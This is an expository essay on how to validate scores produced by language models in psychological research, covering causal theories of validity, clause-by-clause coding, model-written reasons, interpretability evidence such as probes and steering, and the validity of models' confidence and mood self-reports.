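So the definition requires a causal link, but not a full account of the process, and the link need not work the way a psychologist would expect. Suppose a model rated the Chinese high school students' depression by the length of their essays. If depression makes students write less, then differences in depression cause differences in the scores, so the scores meet the definition, even though most people would call essay length a shortcut. The causal definition is therefore stricter than the relational view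 about common causes, such as the queues, and more lenient about shortcuts that the attribute itself produces.

One still has to find out whether the link exists, and Borsboom thinks correlations are a poor guide to that. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), he complained that the standard theory of testing leads psychologists to ask how strongly a test correlates with something else instead of how it works. One of his examples is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. White faces share a category with positive words in some rounds and with negative words in others, and the difference in speed is used to measure implicit racial preference. The 1998 paper that introduced the test had no model of how a preference would produce this difference. More than 420 papers had cited it by the time a detailed modelling analysis appeared eight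 years later. That analysis suggested that the scoring procedures were quite problematic.

For the diary scores, such a model would have to cover two links: the worker's mood has to affect what the worker says, and what the worker says has to affect the score. The first link fails if a worker stays cheerful on tape whatever happens, and improving the LLM would not fix that. The second fails if the LLM responds to mentions of queues instead of feelings.

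### How strong the link must be

Scores usually have several causes, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, objects that the causal definition ignores this. If scores on an intelligence test also depend on who had the chance to practise similar questions, she would count that against the test's validity. She concludes that the definition works only where the attribute accounts for all the variation in the scores. The definition seems to work for scores with several causes too, but to set a very low standard. Taken literally, it would count a test as a valid measure of mood if mood explained 1% of the variation in scores and vocabulary explained the other 99%.

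Borsboom and colleagues accepted part of this drawback, writing that a claim of validity in their sense is not a claim of reliability, accurate prediction or freedom from bias. Shepard answers that the public and the courts have learned to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", and that experts can't now switch to a narrower meaning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. The ruling would have been the same even if the tests had measured intelligence well. Shepard does agree with Borsboom and colleagues that validity requires a theory of how people arrive at their answers.

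A recent revision of the causal definition, from Macquarie University, is stricter. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) require a causal link of "sufficient strength", and they hold that such a link is both necessary and sufficient for valid measurement. They also separate measurement from prediction. A diary score that predicted which workers would resign could be useful to an employer without measuring any attribute of the workers.

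Higgins and colleagues admit that showing a link is strong enough will be hard. They suggest starting from the interventionist theory of causation, under which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. For the diaries, this means finding something that lifts a worker's mood but doesn't change the working day, like the good news from home, and seeing whether the score falls.

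Their new idea is to distinguish a procedure's validity potential from the realised validity of the scores it produces. A particular model, prompt and scale might be able to measure negative emotion, which gives the procedure validity potential. But if the transcript is garbled, or the worker is repeating what a supervisor told everyone to say, that day's 0.6 has no realised validity. The distinction is useful for interpreting a single score, because a good validation study doesn't show that every later score is valid.

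### What Messick asked for

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) presents the demand as one about evidence and calls it the "substantive aspect" of validity, one of six aspects that largely match the sources of evidence in the *Standards*. The substantive aspect consists of a theory of how people produce their answers and evidence that they really produce them that way. If a mathematics test is supposed to measure reasoning, for example, researchers would want to know that pupils are reasoning and not recalling worked solutions. They can ask pupils to think aloud, track their eye movements, time their answers or build computer models of the task. Messick thought that studying these processes directly possibly gave the most illuminating evidence of all.

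But Messick was writing about respondents, the people who take the test. In the diary study the respondent is the worker, and the LLM is the scorer. Messick dealt with scoring under the structural aspect, which requires the rule for combining observations to match the theory of how the behaviours fit together. It is reasonable to extend the substantive aspect to the scorer, as the *Standards* do with evidence about response processes, but anyone who cites Messick for this extension should argue for it.

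He also didn't make evidence about process compulsory. He wrote that validity does not require any one form of evidence, provided there is defensible convergent and discriminant evidence. Researchers who leave an aspect out must justify the omission. This puts him closer to Kane than to anyone who would reject all LLM scores until the process behind them is known.

### Theory-naive instruments

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, June 2026) applies a stricter version of Messick's standard to models that label text. Researchers call these labels "codes" and assign them using a set of instructions called a "codebook". Pita calls an instrument "theory-naive" if its coding process bypasses the relations that the theory specifies between the construct, its components and the text. Even with a detailed codebook, worked examples and room to reason, an LLM is theory-naive if its codes come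 from words that merely tend to accompany the construct.

Pita illustrates this with a robot and a boy who find a cave inscription about three people who died there. The robot calls it a warning. The boy has learned that a warning is meant to turn the reader back, whereas a consecration keeps the dead present and sends the reader on. This inscription is a consecration. The robot correctly works out what happened to the three people but misclassifies the inscription because it never checks how the text positions the reader towards the dead. The example is meant to show that a better grasp of meaning would not be enough, so Pita takes no position on whether LLMs understand or reason.

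According to Pita, the path from text to code can be hidden in three ways, called opacities. The instrument has definitional opacity if the researcher gives the model only the construct's name, because then nobody knows what the model associates with it. To remove this opacity, the researcher should spell out the components of the construct as separate instructions. If the model then returns a code without the evidence for each component, the instrument still has inferential opacity, and the researcher should require a quoted passage for each answer. Compositional opacity remains if nobody knows how the model combined the answers, such as whether one missing component rules out the code or the others can outweigh it. The researcher has to write down the rule for combining them.

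The remedies only work in this order, because a model can't quote evidence for a component that nobody has defined. If the model returns only a score, such as 0.6, readers can't see the evidence or the combining rule, even if the prompt's definition of negative emotion is excellent.

### Coding "care" clause by clause

Pita's procedure for removing the opacities is called grain calibration, where "grain" means how finely the researcher splits up a construct. Pita's main example is "care", which moral foundations theory distinguishes from other moral concerns such as authority and loyalty. A text expresses care if it presents a sentient being as suffering, treats that suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it. The researcher turns these conditions into yes-or-no questions, called clauses, and the model must back up its answers with words from the text. The two texts in the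 table are invented.

| Clause | What it does | "They left the old dog chained outside all winter. Shameful." | "The patient was admitted with two broken wrists." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability? | Detects possible cases | Yes: "chained outside all winter" | Yes: "two broken wrists" |
| Is a sentient being's welfare at stake, and not just a negative feeling? | Separates care from its neighbours | Yes: "the old dog" | Yes: "the patient" |
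| Does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering? | Excludes neutral reports | Yes: "Shameful" | No |

A stated rule then combines the answers. For a construct that is either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression. If each *x* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the rule is

$$P(\text{care}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

Software chooses the constant *c* and the weights *w* so that the results fit the codes people gave the same texts. If it chooses a constant of −5 and a weight of 2 for each clause, the text about the dog, with three yeses, gets a probability of 0.73, and the hospital report, with two, gets 0.27. With a cut-off at 0.5, only the text about the dog counts as care, as the theory requires.

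Now suppose the constant is −1 and the weights are 3, 0.1 and 0. Both texts get a probability of 0.89. The clause about the writer's stance is essential to the theory but has no effect on the result, and practically any text that mentions suffering counts as care. If the sample contains few neutral reports of injury, this rule's results will almost always match those of human coders, so the researcher could detect the problem only from the zero weight.

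The researcher then rewrites the clause or splits the construct differently, fits the rule again and looks at the new weights. Pita recommends checking whether clauses that should be separate always get the same answers, which suggests that the researcher has divided the construct in the wrong place. Pita also recommends comparing how well the model does with separate clauses and how well it does when it gets the whole codebook and answers a single question. A large gap suggests that the single answer depends on something the clauses leave out.

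### What the weights can show

A zero weight is a reason to look closer, but a shortcut is only one possible cause. If nearly everyone in the sample who mentions suffering also condemns it, knowing the writer's stance adds little, and the weight on stance will be small even if the theory is right. The weight will also shrink if the model recognises stances poorly. Or the human coders may have marked any mention of suffering as care, in which case the fitted rule copies their mistake. Pita allows that in this last case the weights could count as evidence against the human codes, but only if the clauses have independent support.

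If the researcher scores texts with the rule, the weights determine each code, and the combining step is no longer opaque. But a researcher who keeps using the single question learns little from the weights about how the model codes texts, because software fitted them to people's codes, not to the codes the model gave when it answered that question.

A researcher can also keep rewriting clauses until the weights match the theory. This will probably work eventually, so the match means little until someone repeats it on new texts.

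The more basic objection is that an opaque model still produces the answer for every clause. It might return "yes" to "Does the writer take an evaluative stance?" whenever a text contains an emotional word. Pita's answer is to keep splitting the questions until the wording of the text can settle each one. That works for "Does the text refer to suffering?", but recognising a stance towards suffering takes interpretation, and splitting that question further may leave questions that no longer have anything to do with care. The researcher does gain several small judgements that people can check against a quotation, in place of one large judgement that they can't. This is worth having, though a quotation proves only that the text contains the evidence, not that the model used it.

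Grain calibration also covers only the path from the text to the code. That is enough when the construct is care, which is a property of what someone wrote, but it couldn't establish how a call-centre worker felt. If the theory is mistaken, Pita accepts that the instrument will faithfully measure the wrong construct. Borsboom and colleagues would call such an instrument invalid if the attribute it is supposed to measure doesn't exist.

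### A test on Portugal's national model

Pita's June paper contains no data, and the full demonstration Pita promised for a later paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet. A first application, *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026), came out in July. Pita examined AMALIA, a nine-billion-parameter model that Portugal developed with public money. The construct was authority rather than care, and Pita used a fixed rule instead of fitted weights, so the study doesn't test whether such weights can expose shortcuts.

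The texts were 748 Reddit comments that trained coders had coded in English and that other language models then translated into European Portuguese. A comment counted as expressing authority if it referred to an authority or the social order and also either took a stance on obedience or judged a power-holder's conduct or legitimacy. It also counted if it took a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values, even if it mentioned no authority. Each model coded every comment twice, once by answering a single question given the whole codebook, and once by judging each clause separately, with the rule then combining the answers.

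Pita compared both sets of codes with the human ones using the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every positive case and raises no false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The "recovery gap" is the difference between the two F1 scores. Pita decided in advance to treat a gap below 0.05 as closed and a gap of 0.10 or more as open.

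| Model | Language of instructions | F1, single question | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

AMALIA did well by the usual standard, coming within six points of models eight to thirteen times its size when given Portuguese instructions. But its agreement with the coders fell by half when it had to work through the clauses. The gap was about the same on the 448 comments that Pita had kept out of the pilot study (0.358, 95% interval 0.287 to 0.434). Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory and that shortcuts probably account for the rest.

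AMALIA may simply have been bad at the clauses. It found an authority or the social order in only 17.9% of those 448 comments, although human coders had marked about half the comments in the collection as positive for authority. A birdwatcher can recognise a warbler at a glance and still answer questions about its wing bars wrongly, and we wouldn't conclude that the recognition was a fluke. Pita concedes that clauses tuned on much larger models may be too fine-grained for AMALIA, and leaves tuning them for a small model to future work.

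AMALIA's errors provide some separate evidence for shortcuts. AMALIA found authority in 46 comments where the human coders had unanimously found none. A panel of LLM readers attributed 36 of these errors to cues such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person. But the panel was a single model, Claude Fable 5, run with a charitable instruction and a sceptical one, with a third pass to settle disagreements. One would also expect to find shortcuts among errors, so they don't show how AMALIA arrived at the codes it got right.

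The small gap for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is encouraging but has limits. Pita had revised the clauses over seven rounds against the human codes for the English collection. The Portuguese set includes every comment from that collection with a positive code for authority, so GPT-OSS presumably coded translations of comments that had helped shape the clauses. Two sets of codes can also have the same F1 but differ on many individual comments. Pita rightly says that a closed gap doesn't confirm that the single answer came from measuring the construct. It shows that the model can reach the same level of agreement by following the theory, which is a good reason to use the clauses and the rule instead of the single question.

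The whole study, including the audit, cost only about €30 and required only about ninety minutes of human reading, largely because it reused existing human codes.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Messick counted thinking aloud as evidence about process. Whether a model's written reasons can serve the same purpose depends largely on when the model writes them. Reasons written after the score can't have influenced it. If the model writes them first, they can influence the score, but the model might have given the same score without them.

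Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, had models write out the rubrics they used to score students' answers to science tasks. These rubrics differed notably from those of human graders, and the models often took shortcuts that bypassed the reasoning expected of a human grader. When given good rubrics that reflected human grading, the models scored more accurately, which is evidence that the rubric in a prompt affects the scores. A model's own account of its rubric is weaker evidence of how it scores, since it may list sensible criteria that the model doesn't apply or omit ones that it does.

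Another approach is to train a model to give experts' reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this for the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between counsellor and client. (CARE is their model's name and is unrelated to the moral foundation.) Clients had rated the alliance on twelve questionnaire items after each of 793 text-based counselling sessions in Chinese. GPT-4o used the transcripts to draft a reason for each rating, and one of two licensed counselling experts corrected it, which produced 9,516 reasons. Li and colleagues then trained one copy of a small Llama model on the ratings and reasons, and another on the ratings alone.

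The model trained on reasons predicted the clients' ratings better than the copy trained on ratings alone. Its correlations with them were 0.52 for agreement on goals, 0.50 for tasks and 0.46 for the emotional bond, compared with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.44 for the copy. The counsellors' own ratings correlated with the clients' at only 0.22 to 0.30. The models' correlations varied between groups of clients with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11, so the advantage over the ratings-only copy is modest, but a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also gained on all three. The reasons may have taught the models which parts of a session matter. They may also have helped just by giving the models more text about each session to learn from. Training another copy on reasons written for different sessions would test this.

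Experts rated the trained model's reasons between 4.77 and 4.87 out of 5 for "faithfulness", by which Li and colleagues meant how accurately a reason reflected the dialogue and the client's rating. AI researchers usually use the word differently, calling an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Both GPT-4o and the experts knew the rating when they wrote the training examples, and the clients had never explained their ratings. The model was therefore learning to write plausible justifications for a rating, which is a different skill from reporting how it reached one.

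Li and colleagues nevertheless used the model's explanations to diagnose its errors. In one session the client arrived late and left early, but the model's explanation cited only the client's polite language as evidence of a high level of respect. They concluded that the model tends to overlook behaviour. That is a plausible guess, but it assumes that the politeness cited in the explanation also produced the score.

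The AMALIA study compares a model's reasons with its codes more directly. Pita used AMALIA's answers to the clauses to predict the codes it gave in answer to the single question. In the pilot data, 30% of the comments that AMALIA had coded as authority did not get a yes on any clause. A clause about equality, which Pita had included to identify a neighbouring moral concern, predicted the authority codes about as strongly as the genuine criteria did. So if AMALIA's clause answers are its reasons, they don't account for its codes. The Claude panel also judged that in 54% of the comments where AMALIA had made an error, its quoted evidence was at best partly grounded in the text, though Pita calls this result fragile.

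Researchers can test a single explanation by changing the feature it cites. In the session with the client who came late and left early, they could make the client's language curt, change nothing else, and have the model rate respect again. If the rating stayed high, politeness could not have been the reason. If it fell, politeness did influence the score, though perhaps along with other features.

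## The view that the evidence lies inside the model

Someone with access to a model's internals can change how the model represents a transcript, rather than the text itself, and see whether the score changes. The case for looking inside starts from a limit of comparing scores with human ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that when a model's ratings disagree with those of experts, the disagreement doesn't show whether the model failed to form a sound assessment or formed one and failed to report it.

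A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can download and inspect, has 62 layers, each of which updates 5,376 activations per token. Whatever the model has computed about a transcript must be somewhere in its activations by the time it gives a score, but the activations have no labels showing what they represent.

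### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from activations. To build one for negative emotion, researchers would take diary transcripts that trained readers have already rated, record the model's activations *h* as it processes them, and fit a weight *w* to each number:

$$\text{probe score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

They would then test the probe on new transcripts. If it predicts the readers' ratings there, the activations contain information that correlates with negative emotion. But the probe may have learned to detect something else, such as long queues, if workers who feel bad also mention those. The model might also not use this information to produce its score.

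A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. This helps because the model has to keep track of more properties than it has activations, so a single activation usually responds to several unrelated things. In one well-known case, researchers found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that was active whenever a diary expressed distress, and inactive when it only mentioned queues, would be better evidence that the model represents the two separately than a successful probe would be.

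Steering goes further and intervenes. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) trains a probe for traits such as risk-seeking on layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B, and then uses the probe's weights to change the model's behaviour. The weights define a direction, which the researchers scale to length one, multiply by a strength *λ* and add to the activations:

$$h' = h + \lambda \hat{w}$$

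The remaining layers then run as usual. If adding a direction for negative emotion raises the diary score, subtracting it lowers the score, and random directions of the same length do neither, then whatever the direction represents can affect the score. A researcher would also want to check that the score for work-related content does not change, because a direction that simply makes the model output higher numbers would pass the first test too.

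Three claims about the worker's score of 0.6 are easy to confuse. The first is that the model represents something that correlates with negative emotion, which a probe or a sparse autoencoder can show. The second is that this representation drives the score, which only steering or a similar intervention can show. The third is that the representation follows how the worker feels, which none of these tools can show because they examine only the model.

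### Judges that represent more than they report

Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B rate the same 1,600 summaries of news articles, and recorded the models' activations at the last token before each rating. The summaries came from SummEval, a collection in which three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

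The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose Gemma's activations at layer 53. Depending on the criterion, only 132 to 152 features were active at all, and 42 to 87 of those were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on ones they had rated badly. When the researchers shuffled the experts' ratings and repeated the selection, they found only 2 to 5 such features, so most of the original ones were not selected by chance.

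Probes that used only these features then predicted the experts' ratings of 320 summaries held back for testing. The table compares these predictions with the scores the models gave. Agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly, 0 when they match no better than chance, and negative when they disagree systematically.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Probe on Gemma | Qwen's score | Probe on Qwen |
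|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe agreed with the experts better than the model's own score did in seven of the eight comparisons, although the two differences for relevance are small enough to be sampling error. The difference is most striking for fluency. The prompt specified text without formatting problems, and the summaries in SummEval are all in lower case, so the models may have given every summary a lower score for missing capitals while still representing the differences that the experts cared about. Whatever the reason, someone who had found the representation of fluency first and concluded that the fluency scores were valid would have been badly wrong.

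The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings and the models were given none. Haldar and colleagues therefore used the same ratings to fit a formula that adjusted the models' own scores. This improved the scores, but the probes still did better. Simple statistics of the summary text were far worse than the probes at predicting fluency, so the probes probably weren't just measuring something like length.

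Still, the probes learned from expert ratings, so if the experts had rated fluency badly, the probes would have learned to do the same. An outside reference measure is therefore still necessary. The features were also hard to interpret. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's features in the public database Neuronpedia mention numbers and code, not anything a reader would recognise as summary quality. Probes that used all 5,376 raw activations did about as well, so in this study the sparse autoencoder mainly showed how little of the information was needed.

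### Moving a score from the inside

Haldar and colleagues call their evidence correlational and say that steering would be needed to find out whether the models use these features when scoring. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did steer models during scoring, but they were looking for a fault. They had models rate the same answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 10, with and without cues that should not affect the score. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the average score from Llama-3.1-8B by 1.56 points. Attributing the answer to GPT-2, an old and weak model, lowered the score by 0.38 points.

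The researchers compared the model's activations with and without the cue and extracted the direction in which they differed. Adding this direction to the activations for an answer without the cue produced a score much like the biased one. Subtracting it when the cue was present undid most of the shift in the score. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Directions extracted from other cues moved the scores less than half as far as the matching direction, but much further than random directions did. If each direction had only represented "give a lower number", they should all have worked equally well.

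This is good evidence that the representation of an irrelevant cue can drive a score. Xu and colleagues note that they found a way to control the biased scores, but that the bias may also arise in other ways, which may even be more usual. To support a distress score, a study would have to show that steering the model's representation of distress, the construct being measured, changes that score but not others.

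They also found that a simple formula, using only the model's activations, could often tell when a cue had lowered a score. Given one affected and one unaffected score from three benchmarks it had not been trained on, the formula would pick out the affected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. This kind of monitor can give reason to doubt a particular score, whereas an ordinary validation study gives only an error rate for scores in general.

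### From the representation to the worker

The diary study used only behavioural data. Jeong and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same transcripts, and most of the results held up. They consider this consistent with stable internal representations driving the scores, but their data can't settle the matter, so they suggest steering as a direct test. They could not have run that test on GPT-5.2 themselves because OpenAI does not release the model's weights, and studying Gemma's activations would not establish how GPT-5.2 produces its scores.

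In support, they cite *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which they say found that a language model has internal representations of emotion concepts and that intervening on them changes its output. That makes it plausible that a model scoring a diary for negative emotion uses something like a concept of negative emotion, and not just a tally of unhappy words. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 did so with these diaries.

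Another result from the same study makes it harder to infer the worker's emotions from the model's internal representations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites the study for the finding that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text. For example, a worker's diary entry might read, "The customer screamed at me for ten minutes, and I just felt sorry for him." A probe could correctly detect anger in this entry, and steering could show that the anger representation raises the anger score, even though the worker was not angry.

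More generally, internal evidence can't distinguish between workers whose transcripts are identical, because the activations depend only on the prompt, the transcript and the model. If one worker is sincere and another says the same words to please a supervisor, the activations will be the same apart from rounding, and so will the result of any probe or steering experiment. Better tools won't help, because the difference between the two workers isn't in the model's input.

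Only data from outside the model can connect the score to the worker's state. Jeong and colleagues asked the workers to rate their stress from 0 to 10 at midday and in the evening. The day's stress rating was about 0.68 points higher for each standard deviation that a worker's negative-emotion score rose above that worker's own average. This association supports reading the score as at least partly a sign of the worker's state, and researchers could have found it without knowledge of GPT-5.2's activations.

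In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that the evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. If they use a model as a tool, for instance to code text, they need evidence such as agreement with human coders or with an established instrument. They need evidence about mechanism only if they claim that the model works like a human mind. Lin seems right that researchers can use a model to code diaries without examining its internals. But internal evidence could still help to predict when the scores will fail. If steering showed that the diary scores depend heavily on mentions of queues, a manager would know not to trust them after the call centre had hired more staff and the queues had gone.

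### Calibration and discrimination

The situation is different when a model rates itself, for example by answering a trivia question and adding that it is 70% confident. If this number describes a state at all, it describes a state of the model, which researchers can look for in the activations. They can also check whether the answer is correct.

Stated confidence can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group *b*, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n* in the group:

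$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Item-level discrimination is the extent to which a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

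Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to the seven correct answers and 85% to the three wrong ones.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B's calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.29, which is poor, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can spot every mistake. So a low calibration error alone doesn't make an individual confidence score very meaningful. It can describe the answers as a group without describing each one, just as a town's average income need not match what each resident earns.

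### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its stated confidence in trivia answers. The model's calibration error was 0.12 and its AUROC 0.71, so its stated confidence was somewhat informative about whether its answers were correct. The researchers wanted to know whether the model assesses an answer while producing it or only when asked how confident it is.

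In the prompts Kumaran and colleagues used, the question and answer came first, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. A model's activations at one token can depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. Yet they found that steering those activations raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated. Steering at the next token had no effect.

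They then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence in a high-confidence answer, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect. The line break is therefore unlikely to store only the content of the answer.

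Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the words in its answer explained only 10%. Stated confidence apparently also depends on some assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering.

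Internal evidence can come much closer to a model's confidence than to a patient's stress, because the patient's feelings are outside the model and its activations might miss them. If "confidence" means an assessment of the answer that the model has already made and draws on when asked, Kumaran and colleagues have shown that such an assessment exists and influences the reported number. They also found that probes could read the model's confidence from several tokens at which steering had no effect, so a successful probe does not by itself show that the activations it reads influence the number.

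The researchers distinguished high from low confidence by what the model had said, so the direction they found is the one that leads to confident statements. It might represent the model's estimate of being right, or something cruder, such as how familiar the topic is. Knowing how the model produces its stated confidence also doesn't make that confidence accurate. The average probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.75, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did. The evidence is also limited to questions with short answers and a few models whose internals researchers could examine.

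### Screening confidence reports

For many uses, whether a confidence report is informative matters more than where it comes from. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a method for checking this from clinical personality tests. These tests include scales that detect people who deny every fault or exaggerate every symptom, and clinicians check those scales before interpreting anything else. Cacioli argues that researchers should screen models' confidence reports in the same way, without claiming that models have personalities or inner doubts.

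Twenty models answered up to 524 questions each. After each answer, they had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. A model failed the screen if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its correct ones, withdrew at least half of the answers that nearly all models kept, or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and Qwen 80B Think, which kept 97.4% of its wrong answers.

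The correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being correct averaged 0.18 among the sixteen models that passed the screen and −0.20 among the four that failed. Cacioli presents this difference as the central evidence for the screen, but one of the screen's rules guarantees part of it. A model breaks that rule if it withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes its correlation negative. Three of the four models that failed had broken it.

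DeepSeek-R1 is an odd case. Its correlation was −0.80, which Cacioli counts among the signals with little or no information about correctness. A signal that is so reliably backwards is in fact very informative, and someone who trusted the answers that R1 withdrew would have done well. What fails is the interpretation of "withdraw" as a sign of doubt. (The size of the effect is uncertain, because the figures for R1 don't fit together. It reportedly withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers and bet on every answer, yet did both on only 37.1% of the correct ones.)

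Passing the screen doesn't mean much by itself. As Cacioli acknowledges, a simulated program that kept 80% of its answers at random passed. Only the correlation with correctness could show that its choices were random. The models that passed had an average correlation of 0.18, which is weak support for acting on any one report. Twelve of the twenty models also had different profiles depending on whether they judged an answer afterwards or chose beforehand whether to attempt the question. Validating a model on one kind of confidence question therefore may not validate it on another.

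Confidence scores can be validated without access to activations, because the model's answers can be compared with known correct answers. If a hospital wants to know how often a model is right when it reports 90% confidence, it can count how many of those answers were correct. The internal evidence instead shows what the model draws on when it produces the score.

### Ratings of mood and personality

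A model's rating of its own mood can't be checked against a known correct answer, so validating it depends more on internal evidence. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They asked after every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, without leaving the question in the conversation. They also built probes for the four states from responses the models wrote when told to be happy or sad, bored or interested, and so on.

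The ratings hardly followed the probes. Over a conversation, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while their probe scores fell. Even where rating and probe were positively and significantly related, the probe score for the response just before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating. Measured after the question, just before the model answered, the probe score explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe score by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last response shifted it by as much.

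Steering along the probe for the rated state changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. So the representation can influence the rating, as in Xu and colleagues' study. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more than the probe for happiness. The ratings were also nearly as closely related to the model's ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant". A self-rating may therefore be a poor measure of the state it names even when there is evidence that a representation affects it.

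Martorell and Bianchi conclude that such ratings should not be used to measure a model's state unless someone shows that they track its state before the question. The probes may also be wrong, since they come from models playing a part and may measure the mood of the writing. After the question, they may partly pick up the rating that the model is about to give. When a probe and a rating disagree, there is no third measure to show which is right. In the study of confidence, by contrast, the activations before the request did shape the answer. But the two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that models are better at reporting confidence than mood.

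Researchers can also compare self-ratings with behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* gave personality questionnaires to twelve open models. According to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the models produced coherent profiles that failed to predict their choices. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the questions were too broad, just as asking people whether they are generally cautious predicts little about how they will play a particular card game. They therefore also asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific task that followed.

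When the questionnaire was still in the conversation, the specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others' opinions, while the correlations for broad personality traits stayed below 0.10. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. Even so, a user who took a model's stated intention at face value would wrongly expect less stereotyped responses.

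Part of the agreement arose because the model's questionnaire answers were in the same conversation as the task. When the two were run in separate conversations, the link held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for giving in to others. This matters when testing a model before deployment, because a user's conversation will not contain the questionnaire.

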